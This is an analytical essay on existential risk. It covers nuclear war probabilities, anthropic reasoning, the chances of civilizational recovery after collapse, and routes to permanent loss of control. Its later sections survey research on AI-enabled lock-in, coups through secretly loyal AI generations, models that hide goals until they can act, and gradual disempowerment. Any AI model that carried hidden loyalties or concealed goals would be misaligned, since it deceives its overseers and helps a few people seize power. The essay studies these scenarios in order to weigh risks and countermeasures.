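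Hellman estimates the risk of a major nuclear war at about 1% a year, give or take a factor of three. He thinks 10% is too high because the world had gone 66 years without one when he wrote. He thinks 0.1% is too low because it implies that present policies could continue for about a thousand years. He would expect about fifteen crises like the Cuban missile crisis in that time, and thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war.

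Hellman's lower limit depends on how dangerous the Cuban missile crisis was. If each such crisis has a one in three chance of causing a nuclear war, which is Kennedy's lower figure, fifteen of them will almost certainly cause at least one. At Bundy's odds of one in 100, the chance is only 14%. If one such crisis happens every 66 years, the yearly risk is 0.5% at Kennedy's lower figure and 0.015% at Bundy's. Ord's estimate of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war this century is about 0.05% a year, which is between the two but below Hellman's minimum.

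False alarms can also be interpreted in opposite ways. In 1960 an American early-warning system reported a Soviet missile launch with 99.9% certainty. When no other system raised an alarm, officers realized that it had detected the rising moon. Rethink Priorities noticed that many such incidents end in a similar way. This may mean that the checks work and an accident is unlikely to become a war, or it may mean that the world has been lucky. An earlier study that Rethink Priorities cites used such incidents to estimate the yearly risk of an accidental war between the United States and Russia. Its median estimate was 0.9%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%.

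The peaceful endings of past close calls are some evidence that each carried a low risk of war. One list includes eighteen close calls that began with accidents. If each had carried a 10% chance of war, the chance of escaping all eighteen would have been 15%. If each had carried a 1% chance, it would have been 83%. The record therefore supports 1% over 10% by between five and six to one, but it is little help in choosing between 1% and 0.1%.

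### From nuclear war to existential catastrophe

None of these figures is an estimate of existential risk. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* points out that some nuclear wars would not even be global catastrophes, such as one limited to a few high-altitude explosions meant to disable electronics.

*Nuclear weapons problem profile* puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next hundred years at 20–50% but the existential risk from one at around 0.01%. On those numbers, only one nuclear war in 2,000 to 5,000 would be an existential catastrophe. Ord thinks one full-scale nuclear war in fifty would be. His estimate of the existential risk is ten times as high as the profile's, even though he considers a full-scale war much less likely than the profile considers nuclear war in general. The years since 1945 can't settle that disagreement, because there has been no large nuclear war to show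 how survivors would fare.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban crisis to argue that human-made risks probably exceed natural ones. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, Kennedy's lower odds of war would put the risk in 1962 at about one in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound for a year of natural risk. The comparison is less decisive than it first appears, because Bundy's odds would put the risk at one in 100,000, slightly below their one-in-ten bound.

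### Only survivors look back

Every inference from humanity's survival is open to the objection that nobody would be here to observe the alternative, extinction. The objection matters little for nuclear war, since most nuclear wars would leave survivors to record them. It is more serious for hazards that would kill everyone.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the past looks safer than it was, because observers can't find events in their own past that would have prevented them from existing. They call this hidden part of possible history the "anthropic shadow". Suppose that in any million years there is a 50% chance of an eruption as large as Toba's, and that humans have a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 worlds like ours, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive in 50 of them. People would also be alive in the 500 worlds without an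 eruption, so 50 of the 550 inhabited worlds, or about 9%, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption, 50%, is 5.5 times as high. If nobody could survive an eruption, no inhabited world would have one in its past, however common eruptions were.

Ćirković and colleagues apply this to the fear that particle accelerators might trigger a vacuum collapse that would destroy the Earth. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had answered that cosmic rays cause more violent collisions, and that the Earth and Moon have survived them for 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reply that any observers would find their planet intact, so the Earth's survival doesn't show that the risk is low. They argue instead from the Earth's age. If such disasters were common in the universe, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster struck, but the Earth formed rather late.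 From this they estimate that the rate of such disasters in our galaxy is below one in a billion per year.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the shadow undermines their bounds by supposing that humans needed some further development, such as language or science, before they could study their own past. If that development arises from a single chance event, correcting for the shadow less than doubles the bounds, however rare the event is. This is because, where extinction is frequent, the few species that reach science must do so unusually early, and so they look back on a short past. The correction is large only if science almost never arrives early, for example because it always takes about 200,000 years.

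Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed, because a belief should fit the evidence a person has, and it doesn't matter in itself that they couldn't have had different evidence. The 5.5-fold figure describes what survivors will probably see if the chance of an eruption is 50%, but survivors need to estimate that chance from what they see.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose the record covers eleven periods of a million years, with one eruption, which people survived. That is the frequency survivors should expect if the true chance is 50%. But compare that hypothesis with a true chance of one in eleven:

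- If the chance is 1/2, the probability of one eruption in a given period and none in the other ten is (1/2)^11, or about 0.0005.
- If the chance is 1/11, the same probability is (1/11) × (10/11)^10, or about 0.035.

The record favours the lower chance by about 72 to one. The 10% chance of surviving the eruption multiplies both probabilities, so it cancels out. Dangerous worlds produce some survivors with misleading records, but so few that the record is still good evidence of a safer world.

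Thomas also imagines a Martian, whose existence doesn't depend on eruptions on Earth, studying the same geological record. She would treat a long quiet period as evidence that eruptions are rare. A person on Earth knows everything relevant that she knows, and being human rather than Martian has no bearing on volcanoes, so he should draw the same conclusion. By the same reasoning, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had no need to adjust their bounds, because the long time humans took to develop science is evidence of a low extinction rate.

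*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier blog post, also rejected the effect, though its author said they were extremely uncertain. Thomas's case is persuasive, and even someone who rejects it has little reason to change the natural bound by more than a factor of two. Thomas concedes that his argument relies on a disputed view about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. Whether the doomsday argument works depends on how the same dispute is resolved.

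### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter and John Leslie argued that people should expect humanity to end sooner than they otherwise would, simply because of when they were born. Suppose that a world will contain either 10 people or 100, with equal probability, and that a woman there learns that she was the seventh person born. If she could equally well have been anyone, her chance of being seventh was 1/10 in the small world and 1/100 in the large one. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that she lives in the small world is now

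(1/2 × 1/10) / (1/2 × 1/10 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 10/11, or about 91%

Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose, again with invented figures, that humanity will either end early, after 200 billion births in total, or last long enough for 200 trillion. A birth rank of around 100 billion is 1,000 times as probable on the first hypothesis as on the second. Someone who first gave early extinction a 1% chance should then raise it to about 91%, without learning anything about asteroids, weapons or AI.

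Thomas's view gives a reason to doubt this argument. Suppose that a fair coin, tossed after the tenth birth, will determine whether another ninety people are born. Under the argument, the seventh person should be 91% confident of extinction, although the coin hasn't been tossed yet. Thomas thinks a person in an ordinary situation should match her belief to the known chance, here 50%, regardless of what she would have believed if she hadn't known who she was.

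Other philosophers block the argument with the self-indication assumption, which is that one's own existence is evidence that many people exist. In the example, existing at all multiplies the odds of the large world against the small one by ten, and being seventh divides them by ten, so the two worlds are equally probable again. Awkwardly, the assumption also raises the probability of any theory that fills the universe with people, however little other evidence supports it.

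It is also unclear which group a person should imagine being drawn from, since it could include earlier human species or only people able to understand the argument. A related version by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott treats the present as a random point in humanity's lifespan. After *N* years, the chance that humanity ends in the next one is about 1/*N*, almost the same as the 1/(*N* + 2) from Laplace's rule. After 200,000 years, that comes to 0.05% over the next century. Counting births instead of years raises the estimate more than 200-fold, to over 11%, because at roughly 130 million births a year, the next century would add 13 billion people to the 100 billion already born.

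Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, considers a descendant of the doomsday argument that he thinks avoids the original's crucial flaw. The present seems to be a turning point in history, yet any given person is unlikely, in advance, to be among the most important people who will ever live. Our apparent importance would be less surprising if few people came after us, so it should make us more confident that humanity won't outlast the present era. Mogensen doesn't think the argument forces anyone to accept this conclusion. It also doesn't apply to someone who doubts that the present is especially important.

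## Whether civilization could recover from a collapse

Most of the disasters that people can describe in detail would leave survivors, so whether such a disaster is existential depends on what happens to them. They could die out within a few decades, or live on for thousands of years without regaining industry, until a natural disaster killed them. Luisa Rodriguez studied both possibilities in research that the Forethought Foundation funded. According to the 80,000 Hours interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, she may have spent more time on the first possibility than anyone else.

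### Three disasters and their survivors

Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, imagined three disasters and asked whether each would lead to extinction within about a generation. She defines collapse as nearly all the world's industrial food, water, power, transport and government systems failing for more than six months. She answered in phrases such as "very unlikely", each standing for a range of probabilities. The last row of this table shows those ranges, as quoted by Grilo (2022) in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*.

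| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Moderate pandemic | Nuclear war | War with nuclear and biological weapons |
| Killed at once | 50% | 90% | 99.99% |
| Left alive | 4 billion | 800 million | 800,000 |
| Damage to infrastructure | None of importance | Major | Extensive |
| Change in climate | None | Severe cooling, for ten years at most | Severe but temporary cooling |
| Expected to survive the aftermath | Millions to hundreds of millions | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Tens of thousands |
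| Chance of extinction | Below 0.01% | 1–10% | 10–30% |

In the first case, Rodriguez doubts that civilization would collapse everywhere, because four billion people could probably keep some systems running. If it did collapse, the food in shops and warehouses would feed billions of people for only several months to a year, and she expects them to fight over it. Once the population had fallen to 10 to 100 million, the remaining supplies might last up to a decade or more. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilization, calls this the "grace period". City dwellers could use it to learn to farm.

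Survivors might find it hard to learn the skills they need. More than 100 members of the Franklin Expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. Rodriguez checked a best-selling survival manual for the skills that such explorers had lacked and found almost all of them, though reading about a skill is not enough to master it. Her better argument is that between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming. Even if only a small share of them kept their land and seed, tens of millions of people would know how to feed themselves.

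A nuclear winter, as in the second case, would ruin harvests across the Northern Hemisphere. In models of a war between the United States and Russia, temperatures fall by 10–30°C there and by 5–10°C in the Southern Hemisphere. Farming might still be possible in Australia, New Zealand and perhaps parts of South America and Central Africa. Survivors elsewhere would have to live on stored food, fish and whatever they could grow with less warmth and rain. Rodriguez expects hundreds of millions more to die in the famines and fighting. She estimates that fallout from today's arsenals could make as much as 7.5% of the Northern Hemisphere's land lethal. Abandoned reactors might also melt down, though Australia has only one.

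Food would be less of a problem in the third case, because 800,000 people would inherit more than they could eat before it spoiled. The danger is that they would live in bands smaller than the 100 to 1,000 people needed to sustain a healthy population. If bands of ten were spread evenly over the world's land, each would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Roads, rivers and ruined cities would draw people together, and they might build radios, as prisoners of war did with razor blades and pencils. Rodriguez is less sure that they would want to meet, since they might fear infection.

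Rodriguez tests each answer by treating the survivors as separate groups with independent fates. If the 800 million survivors in the second case form 800 groups of a million, each 99% likely to die out, the chance that every group dies out is about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of ten million, the chance would be about 45%, but she finds it implausible that a group that large would be 99% likely to die out.

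She acknowledges that the groups would not be independent in a nuclear winter. Her range of 1–10% is far above 1 in 3,000 because, in effect, she allows for shared causes and for her own mistakes. Her estimate is a judgement based on little research. She reports spending one to two hours on whether the survivors would destroy one another, and two to three on radiation.

Grilo combined Rodriguez's ranges with predictions from the forecasting website Metaculus of how many people various disasters will kill this century. The resulting chance of extinction from nuclear war was 0.3%, three times Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from nuclear war. But more than a sixth of Grilo's figure comes from futures in which nuclear war kills fewer than 10% of people, including those with no nuclear war at all. Grilo assumed that the risk of extinction rises in a straight line from no deaths to Rodriguez's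 second case, so even a trivial loss of life carries some risk.

### Farming and industry a second time

*What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?* examines a slower way that recovery could fail. Rodriguez drafted it in 2019 and 2020 and published it in 2022, marked as outdated and probably wrong in places. By then she thought lasting stagnation was somewhat more likely than the draft implies, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers. Temperatures might not return to today's level for hundreds of thousands of years.

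Nobody seems to have published a direct replacement for Rodriguez's draft. Some of her research went into William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, according to a comment under MichaelA (2020), *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse*. Later reviews and simulations address some of the same questions, but the draft is still useful because it shows which assumptions the optimistic answer depends on.

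Rodriguez considers a world in which people have lost both industry and farming. After the last glacial period ended some 11,700 years ago, farming arose separately in several regions within about 5,000 years. Rodriguez infers from this that people take up farming fairly readily once the climate allows it.

The Industrial Revolution happened only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. That may mean it needed a rare combination of conditions, or only that it spread too fast for any other country to industrialize independently. China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) had printing, blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery, but its growth stalled in the thirteenth century. Historians disagree about whether it could have industrialized.

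Rodriguez therefore treats industrialization as a random event with an average waiting time *τ* after the start of farming. The chance that it happens within *t* years is

1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*)

Her best guess for *τ* is 10,000 years, about as long as it took the first time. This gives a 90% chance that the wait is between 500 and 30,000 years. In her pessimistic version, humanity was lucky to industrialize as early as it did, and would do so in only one in ten reruns of history. Solving 1 − e^(−10,000/*τ*) = 0.1 gives a *τ* of about 95,000 years, though her figure is roughly 90,000.

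A second attempt would differ from the first because people would live among the remains of our civilization. Rodriguez guesses how much each difference would speed up recovery or slow it down:

| Difference from the first time | Speed, compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Salvaged materials, but fewer easy natural resources | 0.5–1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1–2 times |
| Faster population growth, thanks to hygiene and basic medicine | 1.1–3 times |
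| Surviving institutions and values | 5–10 times |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9–1 times |
| All five multiplied together | 2.7–90 times |

Depleted resources matter most for the first row. Miners have already taken much of the easily reached coal and most of the sulphur in accessible volcanic deposits. Rodriguez replies that one American surface mine produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice Britain's entire output in 1850. Survivors could not match that rate without the mine's modern machinery, but its coal lies near the surface. Charcoal, water and wind could supply more energy, and survivors could make sulphuric acid from pyrite, a common mineral. They could also melt down scrap metal instead of smelting ore. A salvaged precision screw could spare them the 200–300 years of gradual improvement it took to make the first good ones. Rodriguez thinks the remaining resources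 would be enough for one recovery or perhaps a few, but is much less sure they would be enough for many.

On knowledge, she counts about 80,000 libraries in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books in such climates can last for centuries. But people can lose a skill even with examples in front of them. Builders mostly forgot how to make concrete and didn't relearn it until 1824, even though the Pantheon's concrete dome was still standing in Rome. Small populations are especially likely to lose skills, because few pupils outdo their teachers.

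The largest multiplier, the one for institutions, has the weakest support. Rodriguez calls her view of institutions "very speculative". Without that row, the combined effect would range from about half the original speed to nine times it. Her forecast of a quick recovery therefore depends mostly on the guess that customs such as property rights and the scientific method would outlive the societies that practised them.

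With all five multipliers, recovery takes 100–3,700 years on her best guess and 1,000–33,000 on her pessimistic one. She then asks whether a natural disaster would end humanity first. If recovery and extinction both come at random, after average waits of *R* and *E* years, the chance that recovery comes first is

*E* / (*E* + *R*)

For *E* she uses 870,000 years, from the limit on natural risk that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from the two-million-year record of the genus *Homo*. The chance of recovery is then 97% if *R* is 30,000 years and 99.99% if *R* is 100 years, which are the ends of the range in her summary. The most cautious limit, one extinction in 14,000 years, would reduce the 97% to 32%, but at that rate humanity would have had only a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long.

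The calculation assumes that people will industrialize sooner or later if nothing kills them. If there is instead a 10% chance that a ruined climate or a shortage of fuel makes industry impossible, the 97% drops to 87%, a larger reduction than all the natural disasters in the calculation cause together.

Several readers of the draft thought Rodriguez was too pessimistic about timing. One expected recovery within about 200 years, even if survivors had to start from hunting and gathering. This reader argued that most of the time in the past went into inventing things, and that survivors would already know aeroplanes and cannons were possible. Another worried that fighting after a collapse might kill most of the people inclined to read books and rebuild.

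### Past declines and simulated collapses

Florian Jehn reviewed the historical evidence in *How long until recovery after collapse?* (Existential Crunch, 2024). For prehistory, he relies on researchers who pooled radiocarbon dates from 16 earlier studies to estimate how populations rose and fell over 30,000 years. Larger populations leave more remains, so a period with few dated objects suggests a decline. Every region they studied had regular declines. Most took 100–500 years to reverse, and the longest took 2,000 years.

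Societies that had been through more declines recovered faster, which Jehn considers a bad sign for a modern civilization with little experience of decline. These declines were also regional, so a valley that lost its farmers could get seed, animals and skills back from its neighbours. After a global collapse, the neighbours might have lost them too.

To estimate how long a complete restart would take, Jehn divided the path to industry into three steps.

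| Step | Typical time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering to established farming | 2,000 years | Early farming in the Near East |
| Early farming to a complex pre-industrial state | 2,500 years | The histories of 23 regions |
| Pre-industrial state to modern industry | 500 years | The falling share of workers in farming since about 1500 |

The steps total about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. These estimates assume favourable conditions, and Jehn is much less sure that each step would happen. He thinks the middle step would probably happen again, because it has happened independently in several parts of the world. But modern humans existed for nearly 200,000 years before anyone farmed, which is worrying unless the climate held them back. If the Earth is not too badly damaged, he expects people to regain pre-industrial levels within a few thousand years, but he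 calls anything beyond that "quite uncertain".

Jehn and Rodriguez disagree more about whether survivors would industrialize again than about how long recovery would take. The time matters far less, because at a natural extinction rate of one in 870,000 a year, waiting 5,000 years adds an extinction risk of only about 0.6%. The historical record has one clear case of independent industrialization.

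Computer simulations can't supply the missing cases. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated ten imagined futures over 1,000 years, 200 times each. In the model, a civilization uses up a stock of resources at a steady rate. It collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes, lies dormant for a period, and restarts with a fraction of its original stock. Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run.

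One of the seven is a rural society called "Living with the Land". It starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. After a century of dormancy it regains a tenth of the original stock, 60 units, which lasts 24 years. If it repeats that cycle for the rest of the thousand years, a hand calculation shows it is active about 38% of the time, the same share as in the simulations. The researchers had assigned no resource depletion and no disasters to the two futures that never collapsed.

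Blanco and colleagues say that their values for collapse and recovery do not come from observation. Every collapse in the model also ends in a recovery, so the results can't be used to estimate how likely recovery is. The model does illustrate how a poor restart can lead to further collapses. In most of the futures, the rate at which a civilization used resources and the fraction it got back made the most difference. The share of technology that survived a collapse made almost no difference, because nothing else in the model depends on it. The simulations are therefore a poor test of Rodriguez's hope that surviving knowledge would speed up recovery.

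### Why rebuilding might fail or turn out badly

Luke Kemp, a scholar of collapse at the University of Cambridge, thinks a modern collapse would be worse than past ones suggest. In the interview *Self-termination is most likely*, he says that earlier collapses were regional and often improved ordinary people's lives by freeing them from taxes and domination. People grew taller and healthier after the fall of Rome. But rulers tend to fight to regain control, and some of them now have nuclear weapons. People also depend far more on large systems now and could not easily return to farming. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp expects a modern collapse to be long-lasting and worse than any before it.

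Rodriguez would agree about the suffering, since most people die in all three of her cases. Her subsistence farmers are a partial answer to Kemp's point about dependence, because enough of them might survive to keep farming going even if nearly everyone in the cities died. A collapse could also last a long time without being permanent.

A second disaster could strike while people were still rebuilding. Rodriguez left this out of her first study, and in the second she counted only natural disasters. But survivors might also be left with a warming climate and working weapons. One reader of her draft suggested that a persistent disease could prevent people from living close together, which civilization largely requires.

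The same reader thought scarce fuel might keep people poor indefinitely, not just delay industry. In a poor farming society, population tends to grow until it has used up any gain in output. Britain escaped this trap because its economy grew faster than its population. If coal and ores cost more the second time, growth might be too slow to escape. A reader of Jehn's review argued similarly that coal itself drove industrialization, so its depletion makes a second industrialization unlikely. Someone replied by pointing out that cities and landfills are full of refined metal and that some coal is still easy to reach. They recommended the work of Haydn Belfield, whose research and advice Rodriguez had relied on heavily. Belfield's chapter "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk" is in Routledge's *How Worlds Collapse* (2023).

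Kemp's chapter in the same book is about how inequality makes societies fragile. He explained on the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) that settlements tend to begin fairly equal, then power becomes concentrated, and they often collapse once inequality is high. If he is right, a rebuilt civilization could develop the same weakness. It might also have worse values than ours. The reader who raised the problem of fuel feared that such a society would build advanced AI and make those values permanent. This reader put the average loss of humanity's long-term potential from such a catastrophe at around 10%.

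Another reader of Rodriguez's draft took recovery to mean regaining roughly the technology of 1945. Even a full recovery would bring back the technologies that endangered people before. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* (2022) therefore defines success as eventually settling other star systems, and a civilization may collapse several times before it gets there.

An invented example shows what this changes. Suppose that a civilization with dangerous technologies has a 60% chance of reaching lasting safety, a 30% chance of collapsing and a 10% chance of dying out. After a collapse it recovers with probability *r* and faces the same odds again. Its overall chance of success, *S*, is then

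*S* = 0.6 + 0.3 × *r* × *S*, so *S* = 0.6 / (1 − 0.3*r*)

If *r* is 90%, *S* is 82%, and the chance of success immediately after a collapse is 90% of that, or 74%. A collapse therefore reduces humanity's chance of success by a tenth, and would reduce it further if each new attempt started with less coal or a worse government.

### How much depends on the odds of recovery

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that anyone who predicts a permanent loss must explain why recovery would fail, because evidence that a catastrophe is likely does not show that it would be permanent. The existential risk from collapse is the probability of a collapse multiplied by the probability that survivors never recover from it.

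| Chance that survivors never recover | Existential risk if collapse has a 5% chance | Existential risk if collapse has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.02% |
| 3% | 0.15% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 10% |

The first two rows fall within the range in Rodriguez's draft, and the last is one way to quantify Jehn's doubts about industry. Moving from the first row to the last multiplies the existential risk by 500, while a fourfold difference in the chance of a collapse changes it only fourfold.

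Ord's 0.1% estimate for nuclear war is the chance of a full-scale war multiplied by a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. If he raised that 2% to 50%, his estimate for nuclear war would be 2.5%, not far below his figure for engineered pandemics.

MichaelA wrote in 2020 that opinions about recovery seemed to be influencing whether large sums went to work on preventing collapse, and proposed a formal model of the odds of recovery. A commenter objected that the results would almost entirely reflect the modeller's assumptions. The objection is fair, and Rodriguez's multipliers are a good example, but people who fund work on preventing collapse make assumptions about recovery even if they don't write them down.

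The odds of rebuilding have much less effect on Ord's 10% estimate of the risk from unaligned AI, because survivors of an AI takeover might not be free to rebuild.

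## Whether lost control over the future could be regained

How bad it would be for people to lose control over their future depends largely on whether they could ever regain it. Survivors of a nuclear war could at least try to rebuild, but people living under a tyranny that nobody could overthrow would have no chance of regaining control, even if their cities and farms were intact. The same would be true if a misaligned superintelligence took over and let people live, or if people gradually handed so many decisions to machines that they could not take them back.

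### How tyrannies have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote a chapter on totalitarianism for a 2008 book about global catastrophes. In a summary on Econlib (2005), he wrote that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes was that they did not last very long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after twelve years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. Caplan thinks a regime's lifespan depends mainly on succession, because later leaders may lack the founder's zeal and lose heart when they compare their country with its rivals.

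Rulers also need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. In Romania in December 1989, the army changed sides during a revolt, and Nicolae Ceaușescu's government fell within days.

A lasting tyranny would have to block every one of these ways out. Suppose, for illustration, that each year a regime has a 1% chance of ending through a succession, 0.5% through revolt, 0.5% through the defection of its own forces and 1% through foreign pressure. The total is about 3% a year, so the regime would last 33 years on average. If technology removed the first three dangers, foreign pressure would still limit the average to 100 years. This is why Caplan worries about world government, which would have no foreign rivals, as well as technology that solves the problem of succession.

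On Econlib (2008), he gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. If the risk is constant, that is about 0.5% per century. A permanent regime must be less likely, since some thousand-year regimes would eventually fall. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* rates such a regime as less likely than some other catastrophes. It would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate its rivals, internal resistance and social change.

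### Machines that enforce a ruler's wishes

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can, would make such a regime feasible. William MacAskill summarizes their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Imagine that one country or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last for ever. It could take four steps:

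1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and make enforcing it the AGI's goal.
2. Replace soldiers and police with AI systems and robots that obey the constitution and stop anyone from building a rival force.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident or attack destroys them all.
4. Run the original copy from time to time to check whether later versions have drifted from its goals.

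MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle disputes about the American constitution.

A ruler might also avoid death. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Future rulers might choose the preferences of new AI citizens and eventually of children. A population designed to support the regime would never rebel, so the regime wouldn't need to spy on it.

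Some people expect the first country to build superintelligence to overcome its foreign rivals too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this the "dominance doctrine". On this view, AI that improves AI would turn a small lead into an insurmountable one, and the leading country could then easily disable its opponents' defences. MacAskill adds that a regime could survive without conquering anyone if defence became much easier than attack.

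No political order has lasted for ever, which seems to suggest that lost control could be regained. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles, but this analogy shows only that past change doesn't guarantee future change. His better argument is that past rulers lost control because they died, could not choose the next generation's values and could not foresee new inventions. Technology could remove the first two obstacles, and the third would disappear once almost nothing was left to discover.

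The argument assumes that people can align an AGI well enough to trust it with an army. Anyone as pessimistic about alignment as Yudkowsky should expect a ruler who tried this to lose control to the machines. The AGI's original copy would also have to judge disputes nobody foresaw when training it, so it might keep its goals and still govern badly. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, lists lock-in as a weak point of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" (*Weak point in “most important century”*, Cold Takes).

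### Seizure of power by a small group

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let one person or a small group take over an established democracy. Coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. With AI, plotters might not need any human soldiers.

In one scenario, a government threatened by a rival rushes to replace its soldiers with robots. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but don't specify which comes first, so some of them later carry out an illegal order. In another scenario, the head of an AI company has already replaced the staff with obedient AI systems, and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the company's head. Each generation passes this loyalty to the next, and the armed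 forces eventually buy a system that has it. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide a goal until they can act on it.

A few officials or executives could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack into the army's robots. After a coup, a general strike would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could even use AI to replace the allies who had helped with the coup.

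These scenarios require AI that outperforms top experts at the relevant tasks. The first two also require armies or governments to rely on it. Davidson and colleagues think that countermeasures, such as audits for hidden loyalties and buying military AI from several suppliers, could make the risk very low. Leaders have more reason to accept limits on power before they know who will hold it. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that agreements to share power will be feasible only if work on them starts before AI greatly accelerates research.

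*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a mid-2026 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), gives a rough idea of how likely experts think AI is to weaken democracy. Of the ten largest economies, the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index classes two, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada. If AI progress is rapid, meaning that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that at least two of these eight will have become authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least three will.

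Without assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian states to stay about the same. Comparing this answer with the one that assumes rapid progress doesn't measure the effect of AI, because the first is a central expectation and the second is the chance of an unusually bad outcome. No change could still be the most likely result even with rapid progress. A rise in the number of authoritarian states would also be much milder than lock-in, since authoritarian countries can become democracies, as South Korea and Taiwan did.

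### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) attributes the change in South Korea and Taiwan partly to their governments' need to invest in education and the rule of law. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. Votes and boycotts also help, but this dependence may matter more, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI removed the dependence, people could lose control of their institutions even if no person or machine seized power.

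Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour for more than a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, companies that insisted on human managers would lose business to those that didn't. People would stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would speed up the change. Wages might rise at first, while some tasks still needed people, and then collapse. People could still live well on dividends or state payments, even as companies devoted a growing share of the economy to purposes no human had chosen. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and some necessities would become unaffordable.

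Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments funded by oil can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and have less reason to listen to everyone else. Taxes on AI profits could have the same effect. AI police would not refuse orders as human officers can, and might stop a protest before it grew. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the law, it might become too complicated for citizens to use without AI.

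The argument about culture starts from the idea that a belief that ruins a community tends to disappear when the community fails. AI systems could keep spreading such a belief. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed a moody and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, which entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but Kulveit and colleagues see it as an early case of a cultural pattern that spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

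People might try to use one institution to correct another, for instance by having the state tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for their income when the state no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing profits to influence politicians and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

### Whether people would notice and act

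People would still own the machines and elect the governments. Owners could tell their AI systems to earn money and spend it as the owners wished. Voters could tax the profits, and honest AI advisers could warn everyone if people were losing control. Competition might also leave AI workers earning only enough to cover their running costs, so they would have no savings with which to outspend people. If AI systems faithfully serve their owners, the more plausible danger is that a few owners end up with nearly all the power.

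Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning each AI system with its makers' intentions is not enough. An owner may see the danger and still hand decisions to AI, because they would otherwise lose to a rival who did. Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it. People who lose their savings today can usually earn more, but they could not if their work had no value.

The history of the British monarchy suggests that a ruling group can keep its formal rights while its power becomes mostly ceremonial, but probably not without noticing. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends them. But earlier kings fought to keep their powers. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and James II lost his throne when he defied Parliament.

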